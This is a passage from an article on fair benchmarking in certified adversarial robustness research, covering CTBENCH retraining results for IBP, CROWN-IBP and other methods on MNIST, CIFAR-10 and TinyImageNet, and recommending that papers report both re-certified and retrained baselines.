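| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 93.62 | 93.95 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 63.24 | 64.41 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.28 | 35.44 | 35.41 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
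| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 | 19.82 | 26.09 | 27.73 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

Most of each of the two large leads remained. At the larger ε on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the published leads were about half a point, more than 70% of the advantage disappeared. The remaining lead on MNIST at ε = 0.3 is 15 images out of 10,000, or 0.15 points. Changing only the strength of the regularization term moves IBP's result there by up to 0.26 points.

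Retraining also changed how the methods ranked. On TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, CROWN-IBP (a variant of IBP with tighter bounds) rose from 17.93% to 22.14%. It was well behind two newer methods, SABR and TAPS, in the published results, but ahead of both after retraining.

For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published hyperparameters gave 93.18% in the new code, compared with 93.10% in the literature. Tuning raised this to 93.80%, so most of the gain seems to come from tuning. Mao and colleagues caution that one cannot cleanly separate the effect of tuning from that of their code corrections, because the corrections made new settings possible. Some older implementations, for example, computed normalisation statistics on only part of a batch, a fault that re-certifying a checkpoint would not reveal.

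The published figures also had an advantage over the retrained ones because, according to Mao and colleagues, the literature reported the best of three seeds. For normally distributed results, this adds about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Mao and colleagues use one fixed seed for all their main results. Giving every method the same seed is transparent, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance, because the same random numbers affect different training methods differently.

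None of these percentages covers smoothed classifiers, but Mao and colleagues suggest that unfair comparisons may also be common in randomized smoothing because papers differ so much in architecture, training procedure and hyperparameters. They recommend a similar benchmark for it as future work. The retrained Gaussian baseline at σ = 0.25 supports their suspicion, but only for one method at one noise level.

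### Publishing both baselines

Retraining by outsiders can improve a baseline, although the usual objection, that rivals have little incentive to tune it, is sound. In *CTBENCH*, the retrained network had a higher certified accuracy than the published one in 26 of 30 combinations of method and dataset setting. Mao and colleagues were comparing existing methods, so they had no new method of their own to favour.

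Researchers with a new method to promote can answer the objection by publishing two rows for each older method, one for the re-certified checkpoint and one for the retrained network. If the two differ by no more than the usual variation between runs, as seems to be the case for consistency regularization, readers can trust the retraining code. If the retrained network is clearly worse, the researcher has probably made a mistake or tuned too little, or the released network was unusually good, and the new method should have to beat the checkpoint either way. If the retrained network is better, as with Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, the checkpoint is out of date and the new method should have to beat the retrained network.

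Retraining in two steps helps. The researcher first follows the old recipe exactly and compares the result with the released checkpoint, then changes the recipe to match the new method's. A gap after the first step points to a problem with the code or settings, while a gap that appears only after the second shows what the new recipe contributes. A researcher who goes straight to the new recipe cannot tell these causes apart. The same approach works for a new architecture, for which no released weights exist.

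The second row requires GPU time, and SmoothAdv on ImageNet may require too much. Researchers who introduce a method could reduce this computation by releasing three networks per setting, trained with different seeds, instead of one. Later researchers could then estimate s_B, the old method's variation between runs, by certifying those networks without training any themselves.
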